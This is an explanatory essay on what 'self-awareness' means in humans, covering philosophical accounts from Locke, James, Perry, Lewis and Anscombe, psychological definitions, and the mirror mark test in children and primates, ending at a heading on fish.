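# Self-awareness in humans: what the word means and whether anyone has it

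## What people mean by self-awareness

Philosophers, psychologists, doctors and management trainers use the word "self-awareness" for different abilities, and a person can have one of these abilities while lacking another. Whether everyone, some people or no one is self-aware depends on which ability the speaker means, and speakers often do not say.

In ordinary English, "self-awareness" has two main uses. People say that human beings are self-aware, meaning that they can think about their own lives and minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) opens with this use, describing humans as conscious of both the world and themselves. People also say that a particular man has no self-awareness, meaning that he does not notice how he comes across. He might talk over everybody at dinner and believe that he was good company. The two uses are compatible, since the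 same man may lie awake that night wondering whether to change his job. Joe Reid almost certainly meant the second sense when he wrote in *Vulture* in May 2026 that an actress played a part with "a convincing lack of self-awareness", a line that Merriam-Webster reproduces as an example of the word.

Merriam-Webster defines *self-awareness* as an awareness of one's own personality or individuality, and dates the word to 1876. Oxford Learner's Dictionaries defines it as "knowledge and understanding of your own character", and gives the example that counselling can help a person to achieve more of it. This is more than the basic self-awareness that distinguishes people from objects, and a person can have more or less of it. Twenty school pupils in the South African province of Limpopo, interviewed for *Discovering the inner voice* (2026), used the word in a sense closer to Oxford's. They explained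 self-awareness as understanding one's strengths and weaknesses and using that understanding to make decisions.

### The self that knows and the self it knows

A person who is aware of himself is both the one who is aware and the one he is aware of. The American philosopher and psychologist William James gave these two roles useful names in *The Self*, a chapter of his *Psychology: Briefer Course* (1892). He called the self as knower the "I" and the self as known the "Me". He added that these are two aspects of one thing, and that people would never give up the common-sense belief that the two are identical.

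James defined the Me very broadly. In an earlier chapter, *The Consciousness of Self* (1890), he had already noted that it is hard to separate what a man calls me from what he calls mine. In the later chapter he included the body, clothes, family, house, reputation and bank account, because a person feels triumphant when these prosper and dejected when they dwindle, much as he does about himself. One part of the Me is the social me, the recognition that a person gets from others. James thought that, strictly speaking, a man has as many social selves as there are people who carry an image of him in their minds.

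This makes sense of the dinner guest. His I works, and he may know a good deal about his own plans and worries. He is wrong about a social me, which exists in the other guests' minds, so he cannot find it by looking inward. But James also opened his chapter with a claim that covers everybody: whatever he was thinking of, he was always "more or less aware of myself" at the same time. If so, the guest was self-aware throughout the meal, even while he was talking. Some later philosophers hold a similar view, that every experience includes an awareness of oneself before any reflection. They call this pre-reflective self-consciousness.

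The seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke already had both a demanding and an undemanding idea of self-awareness. In *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he defined a person as an intelligent being, able to reason and reflect, that "can consider itself as itself" and can grasp that it is the same thinker at different times and places. The words "as itself" exclude some cases of being aware of oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes self-consciousness from the case of someone who looks at an old photograph without realising that it shows him. He is aware of a person who happens to be himself, but he lacks first-person thought, in which one thinks of oneself as oneself, as one does with the word "I".

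Locke went on to say that nobody can perceive anything "without perceiving that he does perceive". This requires much less than his definition of a person does. By this principle, a hungry newborn perceives that it feels hungry, but it can hardly consider itself the same thinking thing yesterday and today. Locke's account allows for this case because it separates the identity of a human being, which consists in the continued life of one body, from the identity of a person, which consists in consciousness. He also thought that who can be held accountable depends on who can be conscious of themselves as the same person over time. If a prince's soul, with all its memories, moved into a cobbler's body, the result would be the same person as the prince and would be accountable only for what the prince had done.

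### Attention, and being right

Psychologists mostly define self-awareness in terms of attention. In *Self-Awareness Part 1* (2011), Alain Morin describes it as the capacity to become the object of one's own attention. He took the idea from Shelley Duval and Robert Wicklund, whose 1972 book began the experimental study of self-focused attention, the temporary state of attending to oneself rather than one's surroundings.

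Morin places self-awareness third on a scale of four levels. At the lowest level, unconsciousness, a person responds neither to the environment nor to himself, as in a coma. At the second, consciousness, he attends to the environment and processes information from it. At the third, he attends to himself, either to private matters such as emotions and traits or to public ones such as appearance and mannerisms. At the highest, meta-self-awareness, he is aware that he is self-aware. Morin gives the example of a person looking at a blue object, who can see it and respond to it without explicitly knowing that he is doing so. He becomes self-aware when he reflects on the experience and thinks that he sees a blue object.

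Locke would have rejected the step from the second level to the third, because he thought that anyone who sees something has some knowledge that they see it. Morin (2017), in *Toward a Glossary of Self-related Terms*, describes a man who drives home from work while thinking about something else. He stops at the red lights and takes the right turns. Morin counts him as conscious of the road but not as aware of himself driving. A follower of Locke would point out that, if a passenger asked, the man could say that the last light was red and that he saw it, so he must have had some awareness of seeing it. Morin could answer that the passenger's question turned the man's attention to himself. The man would give the same reply in either case, so his reply cannot show which view is right.

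Morin defines self-awareness as a capacity, but he notes in his glossary that psychologists typically use the word for a temporary state, which a mirror or a camera can bring on, and use "self-consciousness" for a lasting trait, how often a person tends to turn their attention inward. People outside psychology don't follow this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats "self-conscious" and "self-aware" as equivalents, and in everyday English "self-conscious" means awkward.

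Whether someone is self-aware can depend on whether the word means a capacity, a state or a trait. A woman absorbed in a crossword has the capacity, since she could stop and think about herself whenever she liked, but she is not in the state, since all her attention is on the clues. To judge whether she has the trait, one would have to know her habits and compare them with other people's. Even the trait may be two things. Morin reports that the standard questionnaire for private self-consciousness mixes curiosity about oneself with anxious dwelling on oneself, and that the curiosity tends to go with good mental health and the dwelling with anxiety and depression.

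None of this requires the person to be right. A man may study himself for hours and come away with a false picture. In his glossary Morin therefore separates the self-concept, which is whatever picture a person has of himself, from self-knowledge, which is an accurate one. He takes the gap between people's ratings of their own personalities and the ratings that those close to them give as evidence that many self-concepts are unrealistic. (Friends can be wrong too, so the gap shows that someone is mistaken more surely than it shows who.)

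Attending to oneself may not make one's self-knowledge more accurate. Morin cites several studies from the 1970s in which it seemed to, but Silvia and Gendolla reviewed that work in *On Introspection and Self-Perception* (2001) and concluded that there was little direct evidence for the idea. They thought self-focus makes people keener to be consistent, and that this better explained the indirect evidence. For example, someone who writes in front of a mirror that he is sociable may then chat to a stranger in order to match his description. So an experiment in which self-focus improves the match between what people say about themselves and what they do does not, by itself, show that they know themselves better.

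### Thirty-one articles and their definitions

Carden, Jones and Passmore (2021), in *Defining self-awareness in the context of adult development*, tried to find out what researchers in one field mean by the word. They searched databases for work from 1998 to 2019 under "self-awareness", "self-knowledge" and "self-consciousness", and got 442,290 hits. Screening by title and abstract removed nearly all of them, mostly because they were about other subjects, such as child development or drug abuse, or mentioned the terms only in passing. That left 144 articles, or 86 without duplicates. They read these 86 in full and found that only 29 both defined and discussed the term. They found two more through the articles that these cited, for a total of 31.

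Of the 86 articles that discussed self-awareness in adults, 29, or about a third, defined it. The search also returned hundreds of thousands of other hits, but these were never candidates, so they don't belong in the proportion. The figure covers writing on adult development, especially in management education, counselling and nursing, and a search of philosophy might well have given a different result. But many training courses that promise to increase self-awareness are based on this literature.

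The definitions that turned up conflict with one another. Feize and Faver, in 2019, called self-awareness "ever-present" and said that it "occurs constantly", but Williams, writing about therapists in 2008, called it their "momentary recognition of and attention to their immediate thoughts", along with their emotions, bodily responses and behaviour. Part of the conflict comes from confusing the capacity for self-awareness with the state of being self-aware. Feize and Faver do this within their own definition, adding that everyone has the capacity to focus on the self but does not always use it. Kondrat, in 1999, included "noticing one's surroundings", which is almost exactly what Morin places at the level below self-awareness. A definition that Taylor used in 2010 requires an accurate understanding of one's strengths and weaknesses, while Morin's requires only attention.

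Carden and colleagues also sorted 26 of the definitions by what a person has to be aware of. Nine covered only the person's inner life, two covered only the person in relation to others, and fifteen covered both. So more than half combined abilities that everyday speech separates when it calls humanity self-aware but says the dinner guest is not.

Carden and colleagues also found no clear line between self-awareness and related concepts. When they coded definitions of self-consciousness and self-knowledge, they found the same components: thoughts, feelings, values, behaviour and other people's perceptions. One definition of self-knowledge they reviewed, by Vazire and Carlson, covers accurate perceptions of how one thinks, feels and behaves, together with awareness of how others interpret this, and could be used unchanged for self-awareness. To separate the terms, the reviewers proposed treating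 private self-consciousness as a component of self-awareness and self-knowledge as its product. In their definition, self-awareness gives a person an awareness of their internal state, which drives their behaviour, and of how this affects others.

Their proposal is a reasonable guide for planning a course, but it does not say whether a person with only one half is self-aware. Our dinner guest may observe his own moods acutely. A successful salesman may see how he affects every customer and have no idea why he is unhappy. Neither man is self-aware if the definition requires both halves, but both are if either half is enough.

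Recent definitions still differ. London, Sessa and Shelley (2023), in *Developing Self-Awareness*, define self-awareness as how we see ourselves and our effects on our environment. *Network Neuroanatomy of Self-Awareness* (Kandilas, Samolis and colleagues, 2026) defines it for brain research as the capacity to recognise and evaluate information about oneself, such as mental states, actions, life history and bodily experience. This definition does not mention one's effect on others.

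### Strict and loose criteria

Call what a definition requires of a person its criterion. The trouble with every criterion for self-awareness is where to set it.

If self-awareness means an accurate understanding of one's own strengths and weaknesses, Morin's evidence about unrealistic self-concepts suggests that a large share of the population lacks it, and perhaps nobody has it completely. Other definitions require language. *Do some people with a prolonged disorder of consciousness experience pain?* reports the view of the philosopher Peter Hacker and the neuroscientist Max Bennett that other animals cannot be self-aware, because only language supplies the concept of a self. Taken literally, this view also excludes babies, and it leaves unclear whether an adult who loses language after a stroke is still self-aware.

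A low criterion for self-awareness admits almost anything that responds to itself. William James quoted the philosopher Hermann Lotze's remark that even a trodden worm contrasts its own suffering self with the rest of the universe, though it has no clear conception of either. The psychologist James Gibson argued that seeing always brings information about the one who sees. As an animal moves forward, the scene streams outward from the point it is heading for, and this pattern carries information about both the animal's movement and the layout of the ground. If picking up such information is enough, every animal that finds its way by sight is self-aware, and no human being could fail to be. An even lower criterion would admit a thermostat, which registers heat that it helped to produce.

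Philosophers disagree about what self-consciousness requires. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes two views. On the first, only thoughts that a person would express with "I" are truly self-conscious. On the second, self-consciousness rests on sources of information that can only be about oneself, such as bodily sensation or memory of one's own life, so it comes in degrees and is much more widespread than philosophers have generally supposed.

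Treating self-awareness as a matter of degree helps only if it is a single quantity. Someone who broods on himself all day gives himself a lot of attention but may have an inaccurate view of himself, and there is no agreed way to weigh attention against accuracy. *Self, Me, or I?* (2025), a paper on disturbances of selfhood in illness, argues that many studies wrongly treat self-consciousness as a single thing or equate it with one of its aspects. *The modal-modular model of animal self-representation* (2026) makes the same criticism of research on animals, where researchers may take one test, such as recognising oneself in a mirror, as evidence for or against self-awareness as a whole. It seems better to take each sense of the word separately, with a concrete case, and ask who is self-aware in that sense.

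Four questions are worth asking of any such case:

1. What does the definition count as being self-aware?
2. Does the person in the case meet that criterion?
3. What could produce the same behaviour in someone who did not meet it?
4. Whom would the criterion leave out?

Locke's chapter on identity contains a story that is a good test for definitions of self-awareness. He copied out an account of Prince Maurice, who sent for a famous old parrot while he was governing in Brazil. The prince asked the parrot what it did, and it replied that it looked after the chickens. When he laughed, it insisted that it did, and that it knew very well how. The prince did not speak the parrot's language, so he questioned two interpreters separately, and their accounts agreed. Locke used the story to argue that a rational parrot would still be a parrot and not a man.

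Self-awareness could also be defined as using "I" correctly of oneself. By that definition the parrot is self-aware, if the story is true as told. On the third question, most people will doubt that the parrot was thinking of itself, since a bird can learn a string of sounds and two interpreters can hear sense in it because they expect to. The same doubt applies in principle to a small child who has picked up "I want" as a formula for getting things. On the fourth question, the definition excludes anyone who cannot speak or sign, including people who may know perfectly well who they are. Saying "I" is at best a sign of first-person thought. The easiest way to see what that thought adds is to consider someone who knows facts about the person they happen to be but doesn't realize that they are that person.

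## A shopper follows a trail of sugar: thinking of oneself as oneself

The American philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar on a supermarket floor, pushing his cart up one side of a tall counter and down the other. He wanted to find the shopper with the torn sack and tell him that he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap, but Perry never caught up with him. Finally he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart.

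In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) asked what had changed in his mind at that moment. On the first lap he believed, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. Since he was that shopper, the belief was about him, but he did not yet believe that he himself was making a mess. Once he had that first-person thought, he stopped following the trail and straightened the sack.

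Perry considered several ways of stating the new belief as one more fact about the supermarket, without using "I", and argued that none of them works.

Suppose he had learned that John Perry was making a mess. This would make him stop only if he also believed that he was John Perry, and he would again need "I" to express that extra belief. Perry compares his case with that of General de Gaulle, who liked to refer to himself by name. If Perry had believed that de Gaulle was making a mess and that he himself was de Gaulle, he would also have stopped. The name "John Perry" seems to explain his stopping better than "de Gaulle" does only because we assume that Perry knows who he is.

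A description does not explain why Perry stopped either. He imagines that he was thinking of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi. Again, he would stop only if he believed that he was that philosopher. The description might also be wrong, because Perry might have forgotten that he had shaved and gone to the A&P instead. It would then be false that the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway was making a mess, but Perry's new belief that he himself was making a mess would still be true. So the two beliefs cannot be the same.

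Philosophers call "I" an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who says it, when or where. Perry calls an indexical essential when replacing it spoils the explanation of what someone did. He thinks that other indexicals, such as "now" and "this", can be essential too. A professor who wants to be punctual knows all morning that a department meeting starts at noon, but he gets up to go only when he realises that it starts now. The author of a hiking guide, lost beside a lake, knows the best way out from Gilmore Lake, but he does not move until he comes to believe that this is Gilmore Lake.

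### Seeing oneself without knowing it

Seeing oneself may not be enough for thinking of oneself as oneself. In a variant of the supermarket story, Perry adds mirrors at the ends of the counter. He sees his reflection in one of them, takes it for another shopper, the one he is chasing, and correctly says that this man is making a mess. He has picked out the right man by sight, but he pushes his cart faster to catch him because he doesn't realize that he is that man.

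Something similar happened to the Austrian physicist Ernst Mach, who described it in a footnote to *The Analysis of Sensations* (1914), the English edition of a book he first published in 1886. Tired after a night on the train, Mach got into a bus just as another man appeared at the far end. "What a shabby pedagogue that is," he thought, before realizing that he was looking into a large mirror. He concluded that he knew the typical look of his profession better than his own. As a young man, he had also taken a dislike to a face he saw in the street, then found that it was his own profile, reflected by two mirrors in a shop.

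Mach could still think of himself as himself. He knew that he was tired and that he was getting into a bus. He just didn't realize that a man he could see was himself until he noticed the mirror.

In Sophocles' play, Oedipus is wrong about himself for much longer. He is hunting for the man who killed Laius, the previous king, and does not know that he did it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses him to separate two kinds of knowledge. Oedipus knew that the slayer of Laius would meet a terrible fate, but he did not know that he himself would. When he found out, he blinded himself. Unlike Mach, he also lacked ordinary facts about his past, such as who his parents were, which a messenger could supply. This raises the question of whether a person who lacks a first-person thought is always just missing some fact that somebody else could tell him.

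### Knowing every fact but one's own identity

In English, the same sentence can report either kind of belief. Suppose Jane is judging an anonymous writing competition and reads a story she wrote years ago and has forgotten. She thinks its author is talented. In one sense Jane believes that she is talented, since the author is Jane, but she does not believe that she herself is talented. The philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda pointed out this ambiguity in the 1960s and introduced a pronoun, "she\*", for cases in which Jane knows the thought is about her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "she herself" for the same purpose.

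Castañeda argued that no name or description can replace this pronoun. One of his examples is the sentence "The editor of *Soul* knows that he is a millionaire." Suppose that *Soul* appoints a man as its editor while he is away at sea. He may know that he himself is a millionaire without knowing anything about the editor of *Soul*. Or he may have read that the new editor is a millionaire without realizing that he himself is one.

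In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis used two further cases to argue that facts alone may not be enough. He took the easier one from a paper by Perry. Rudolf Lingens, who has lost his memory, is wandering in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of Rudolf Lingens and a detailed account of the library. However much he reads, he does not know who or where he is until he can say that he is Lingens and that this is aisle five on floor six. Lewis thought that Lingens might work it out if the books convinced him that exactly one person was seeing what he was seeing, and that this person was Lingens. But then he would be relying on what he sees from where he is standing, as well as on the books.

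In Lewis's harder case, two gods live in the same world and know every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each god knows all this but doesn't know which of the two he is. If either found out, he would learn something, even though he already knew every fact about the world. Lewis concluded that knowing who one is means ascribing a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain.

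Doubts about whether such gods are possible do little to weaken Lewis's point. He suggested that they might see every part of their world equally well, and so be unable to tell where they were looking from. It is still hard to imagine someone throwing thunderbolts without noticing that he is the one throwing them. But if a god could tell by feeling his own arm move, he would be using the kind of knowledge that the complete list of facts left out.

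Lewis explained the missing knowledge differently from Perry. He thought every belief is a belief about oneself. Someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does. On this view, anything with beliefs thinks about itself in a minimal way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that every belief would then arguably be a case of self-consciousness.

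Perry separated what a person believes from the state he is in when he believes it. Shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are all in the same state, which is why we expect each of them to look in his own cart, but each has a belief about a different person. Anyone can believe that John Perry is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in that state. This account explains why Perry stopped, and it doesn't require private facts that only he can know or first-person thought in every belief.

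### A broken arm and a pain

Some first-person thoughts don't require people to connect a person they know about with themselves. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein drew attention to this in the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to his students, in a passage that *Wittgenstein and Immunity to Error Through Misidentification* quotes in full. He distinguished two uses of "I". People use it "as object" when they say that they have grown six inches or have a bump on the forehead, and "as subject" when they say that they have toothache or think it will rain.

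In Wittgenstein's example, a man in an accident feels a pain in his arm, sees a broken arm at his side, and thinks that his arm is broken. The broken arm is actually his neighbour's. The man's judgement rests on a true belief, that this arm is broken, and a false one, that it is his, so he is wrong only about whose arm is broken.

Now the same man thinks that he is in pain. He did not first notice that someone was in pain and then decide that it was him, so he cannot have picked the wrong person. Wittgenstein said that it would be nonsense to ask the man whether he was sure that he was the one in pain.

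In 1968 the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker called this "immunity to error through misidentification", the name philosophers still use. By his definition, someone makes an error of misidentification when he knows that one thing has a property and judges that another thing has it, because he mistakenly takes the two to be the same thing. A judgement is immune when the way a person reaches it rules out this error.

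Immunity depends on how the person reached the judgement as well as on what he judged. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a patient named Smith who overhears his psychoanalyst say that Smith is jealous. He concludes that he himself is jealous, but the analyst meant another Smith. If he had based the same judgement on his own feelings, he could not have made that mistake.

The immunity is only to error about whose feeling it is. A person can still be wrong about what he feels, for example by mistaking a sensation of cold for pain. It is also unclear how far the immunity extends, since some patients with schizophrenia say that thoughts in their heads belong to someone else.

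Philosophers also disagree about whether Wittgenstein believed any of this. Wiseman (2019), in *The Misidentification of Immunity to Error through Misidentification*, argues that he held no version of the thesis and was warning readers against describing the two uses in this way. *Wittgenstein and Immunity to Error Through Misidentification* defends the usual reading, arguing in part that Wittgenstein would hardly have rephrased the point about error in his own preferred words if he rejected it. That seems right as a reading of the passage. Either way, the contrast between the arm and the pain does not depend on who first believed in it.

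The contrast explains how a person can think of himself as himself while knowing almost nothing else about himself. Perry's *On Knowing Who I Am* (2023) retells Castañeda's story of a soldier, whom Perry names Elwood Fritchey. Fritchey performs heroic deeds in a battle, and then an injury destroys his memory. He cannot say who he is, but when he feels hungry, he does not have to ask who is hungry.

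### People who call themselves "A"

The most obvious outward sign of first-person thought is that people use "I" correctly. But the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1975 that a word could follow the same rule as "I" without its users being self-conscious.

She imagined people who each have two names. One is a letter from B to Z, worn on the chest and different for each person. The other is A, which everyone has on the inside of the wrist. They use the chest letters to report what other people do and "A" to report what they do themselves. If B sees a hand take an apple and finds an A on the wrist, she may report that A took an apple.

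Each person who says "A" refers to the speaker. This is the rule that the philosopher David Kaplan proposed for "I". But B may be finding out about her own actions exactly as she finds out about C's, by looking. In a crowd she might read the wrong wrist and report that A took an apple when C took it, just as the man in the accident claimed his neighbour's arm. She refers to herself correctly every time she says "A", and she may never think of herself as herself. (Anscombe went on to argue that "I" does not refer to anything, a separate claim that few philosophers accept.)

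Repairing the rule by defining "I" as the word a person uses to refer to herself would make it circular. "Herself" has to mean "she herself", since B already refers to herself with "A" in the weaker sense, and "she herself" can only be explained through "I". The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez called this circle the paradox of self-consciousness.

Other philosophers reply that Anscombe expects too much of the rule. Garret (1994), in *Anscombe and the First Person*, accepts that the rule cannot by itself explain why judgements with "I" express self-consciousness, but thinks it is an essential part of the explanation. *The Self in Question* argues that an account of self-consciousness has to cover both the use of "I" to refer to oneself and the special ways people gain knowledge of themselves, such as memory.

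The story also leaves open what life is like for B. If she feels hunger and has to look at her wrist to find out who is hungry, she is stranger than she first seemed. If she feels it as Fritchey does, she has first-person thought and "A" is her word for "I". An observer who heard only her correct use of "A" could not tell which was true.

The same holds for anyone who says "I". The word is better evidence of first-person thought when the speaker can report being hungry or cold without first working out who is hungry or cold, and acts on the feeling immediately.

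### Does acting require first-person thought?

Perry's story suggests that first-person thought has a special connection with action, since he stopped only when he had such a thought. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever rejected this in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, their main argument uses the example of a man waiting at an airport for someone called Jones. He may already believe that Jones is tall, late and carrying a red suitcase, but he will wave to a particular man only if he believes that this man is Jones. Nobody concludes from this that thoughts about Jones have a special connection with action.

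Cappelen and Dever think Perry's case is the same as the airport case. People may act on a belief about something under one description but not under another, and a true belief about the shopper with the torn sack is no more use to Perry than a true belief about Jones is to the man at the airport. In their view, Perry mistook a general feature of explanations for something special about "I".

Torre and Weber (2019), in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, reply that the two kinds of case differ in what it takes to resolve them. Suppose a man admires a novelist and despises a politician, not knowing that they are the same woman. He can correct his mistake by learning one fact that anyone could look up. Telling Perry that the messy shopper is John Perry will correct his mistake only if he already knows that he is John Perry. Lewis's gods already know every fact of this kind, yet neither knows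 which god he is.

The man at the airport is also a weaker comparison than he seems, because he needs to believe that *that man* is Jones, and "that" is an indexical too. Perry thought it plausible that such words could be replaced with "I" and "now", so that "that man" would mean roughly "the man whom I now see in front of me". If so, the belief at the airport already involves the first person. Cappelen and Dever need not accept this replacement, however. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry still maintains that there are essential indexicals, at least in the sense he gave the phrase in 1979.

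Bermúdez, who bases self-consciousness on information that can only be about oneself, argues that self-consciousness is connected to action. The Open Encyclopedia applies this idea to Perry's problem, saying that people need to know where things are in relation to themselves in order to act. A woman may know that her cup is on the table by the window, but to pick it up she has to see that it is to her left and within reach.

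This is a good defence of a more modest claim than Perry's. A crab also needs to know where things are in relation to itself, but few people would say it has thoughts it could express with "I" if it could talk. Action may require information about one's own position without requiring the full thought Perry had when he realised the sack was his.

So Perry's behaviour doesn't prove what he thought. A tidy shopper might straighten a torn sack in a cart he thought was someone else's, and only later notice that the cart was his own. To a security guard, this would look exactly like what Perry did.

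### Who has first-person thought

If self-awareness is the ability to think of oneself as oneself, every real person in these stories is self-aware. Perry was self-aware even while he was chasing himself, since he knew that he was following a trail and wanted to catch somebody. Mach was self-aware on the bus. The soldier who has forgotten his own name would be self-aware too, because he knows that he is hungry. Only Lewis's gods and perhaps Anscombe's A-users, both invented by philosophers, seem to lack self-awareness in this sense.

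Nearly everyone who can hold a conversation therefore meets this criterion. People in a coma don't, and newborn babies probably don't either. Adults who have lost their speech can still meet it, because it requires a kind of thought rather than the word "I", though it may be harder to find out whether they do.

Meeting it shows very little about how well a person knows himself. Mach remarked in the passage with his footnote that "people know themselves very poorly". The dinner guest was wrong when he judged himself good company, but he had no trouble with first-person thought, because he knew whom he meant. Lewis's gods have the opposite problem. Each knows everything about both gods but cannot tell which of the two he is.

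An adult who says she is hungry and gets herself a sandwich clearly has first-person thoughts. It is less clear whether a one-year-old does, because she cannot yet tell anyone what she thinks, and she might act on her hunger without thinking about herself.

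## A child with a mark on its nose: recognising oneself in a mirror

Psychologists have a test for children too young to say what they think. An adult secretly dabs some colour on a child's face and then shows her a mirror. If she looks at the reflection and reaches for the mark on her own face, she seems to know that she is looking at herself. Psychologists call this mirror self-recognition.

*Wild recognition* (Ahmad, Reiderman and colleagues, 2025) credits Gordon Gallup and Beulah Amsterdam with devising the mark test independently. Gallup, an American psychologist who worked with apes and monkeys, published his version in 1970, and Amsterdam, a clinical child psychologist, published hers in 1972.

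### How the test works

Amsterdam tested children between 6 and 24 months old. According to PsyBlog's *The Mirror Test For Babies Reveals When The Self Emerges* (2024), each child had a spot of rouge on the nose, and the mother pointed to the reflection in the mirror.

Gallup, Anderson and Shillito, in *The Mirror Test*, describe how children's reactions change with age. Towards the end of their first year, most children smile and babble at the reflection as they would at another child. In their second year some become coy or avoid the reflection. At around 18 months a few start using the mirror to find the mark, and by the age of two most do. Ahmad and colleagues report that 65 per cent of the children in Amsterdam's study did so by age two, so about a third of ordinary two-year-olds did not. *Mirror-image responses and the development of self-recognition*, a 1974 study that filmed 77 infants,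 found that 52 per cent of those aged 19 to 24 months recognised themselves.

These percentages are only roughly comparable, because researchers disagree about what counts as passing. In *Emerging Self-Representation Presents a Challenge When Perspectives Conflict*, a child passes by touching the mark, by using a word such as "me", or by giving her own name when someone points to the reflection and asks who it is. She can therefore pass without noticing the mark. Filippetti and Tsakiris (2018), in *Just Before I Recognize Myself*, ignored speech, because the children said the same things, such as "baby", before and after they were marked. But the researchers also counted a child as passing if she moved a hand to the wrong cheek or stared shyly at the mark. By this standard, 15 of their 26 children passed at 18 months.

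Gallup's *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977) describes how he left wild-born chimpanzees alone in small cages, each facing a full-length mirror, for ten days. There were four of them, according to *Simian Selves* (Shmuely, 2026), a history of the test and its use in court. At first they bobbed and made threats, as they would at a stranger. After two or three days they were using the mirror to groom parts of themselves they could not otherwise see and to pick food from between their teeth.

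Gallup worried that other researchers would not trust his impressions. So he anaesthetised each chimpanzee and painted red dye on one eyebrow ridge and on the top of the opposite ear. He had tried the dye on his own skin to check that it had no smell and that he could not feel it. When the animals woke up, he counted how often they touched the marked places with no mirror present. Then he brought the mirror back, and the touches increased more than 25-fold. He also marked some chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. They ignored the dye and behaved as if they were looking at another chimpanzee, so the others must have learned something during their ten days with the mirror.

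Researchers don't anaesthetise toddlers before marking them, so a child might feel the paint. Filippetti and Tsakiris applied it during play and waited about five minutes before bringing the child back to the mirror. None of the children reached for the mark during that time.

### From recognising oneself to having a concept of oneself

Gallup thought that the chimpanzees had shown much more than skill with mirrors. He argued that an animal must already have some idea of itself to work out that it is the one in the mirror. In his words, "Without an identity of your own it would be impossible to recognize yourself." He thought that the chimpanzees had this identity before they ever saw a mirror, and that the mirror let them see themselves as other chimpanzees saw them.

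This argument has a good deal in its favour. When Mach noticed the mirror on the bus, he thought that the shabby man was himself, and nobody can think that without first-person thought. If a child touches her nose because she thinks "that's me", she has first-person thought too. The weak point is that Gallup's argument works only if nothing less than this thought would make her touch her nose.

If, as he argues, a child must have a sense of self before she can recognise herself, then the age at which she passes the test is the latest age at which she could have acquired it. She may have had it for months before she understood mirrors.

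Gallup suspected that the sense of self comes from living with others, and tested this by giving mirrors to chimpanzees that had grown up in isolation. Chimpanzees born in the wild touched their marks 13.5 times as often as the isolated ones did. Two isolated chimpanzees then lived together for three months, and both began to show signs of recognising themselves, while a third that stayed alone did not. This comparison involved only three animals, and Gallup admitted that isolation might simply have damaged their ability to learn.

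### Passing without a concept of oneself

Gallup later said of his experiment, "It didn't require any statistics" (*What do animals see in a mirror*, Nautilus). The British psychologist Cecilia Heyes disagreed, complaining in *Self-recognition in primates* (1995) that Gallup had published only group totals, so nobody could tell how reliable the effect was in individual animals. When Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues tested thirty chimpanzees in 1993, the animals touched their marks an average of 2.5 times without the mirror and 3.9 times with it, and individuals varied widely.

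Heyes suggested that the chimpanzees might still have been groggy during the first count, and might have touched their faces more later because the anaesthetic was wearing off. She proposed comparing how often they touched the marked ear and eyebrow with how often they touched the unmarked ones. Gallup and colleagues report that when Povinelli's group made this comparison in 1997, the chimpanzees touched the marked places almost exclusively, and were most interested in them just after the mirror appeared. This seems to answer her objection about the anaesthetic, which never applied to children.

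Her other objection applies to children as well. Heyes argued that an animal can use a mirror to inspect its own body without having a concept of self. As she had explained in a 1994 article, the animal has to distinguish sensations produced by its own body and movements from those that come from elsewhere, and learn that what it sees in the mirror varies with its movements. Any animal that can run through a wood without hitting the trees can already make that distinction.

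Ahmad and colleagues summarise a similar account by the psychologist Robert Mitchell, in which a child who passes has to understand that things in the mirror correspond to things in the room, and match the movements she sees with the movements she feels. That would be enough to guide her hand to the mark. She would be using the reflection to see her face, as a driver uses a rear-view mirror to see the road, and would not need to think about who was in it.

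*A longitudinal study of the emerging self* (Kristen-Antonow, Sodian and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment that challenges the simplest version of this view. Two-year-olds can find a mark on their legs as well as one on their face. When researchers dressed them in unfamiliar trousers, they had trouble finding the mark unless they had first seen themselves in the trousers for thirty seconds. If matching movements were enough, the trousers should have made no difference, since the legs in the mirror still moved with the child's own. The children seem to have expected to look a certain way and noticed when their reflection didn't match. That takes more than bodily feedback, but an expectation about how one's legs look is still some way short of a thought about oneself.

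Animals can also learn to pass the mark test through training. Parishar, Mohapatra and Iyengar (2021), in *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test*, describe an experiment in which pigeons got food for pecking at a mark in their box, and then for pecking at the same mark on their own bodies. Gallup and colleagues dismissed an earlier experiment of this sort, saying that rewarding pigeons for the response that counts as passing is like teaching people the answers to an IQ test. They added that a pigeon that recognised itself would also use the mirror to preen, and that the trained pigeons did not.

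This reply works less well for rhesus monkeys, which normally fail the test. In experiments described by Ahmad and colleagues, Chang and others trained some of these monkeys to connect a spot of light they could see with one they could feel. The monkeys then passed about as well as chimpanzees do. Afterwards, without being trained to, they used mirrors to groom under their chins and inspect their genitals, the kind of behaviour Gallup asks for.

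This result has two possible explanations, and both are a problem for Gallup. Perhaps the training taught the monkeys how a mirror relates to their own bodies, in which case learning that is enough to produce everything he saw in his chimpanzees. Or perhaps the monkeys had a concept of self all along and the training let them show it, in which case monkeys, and presumably children, can have a concept of self and still fail the test.

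#### A fish that scrapes its throat

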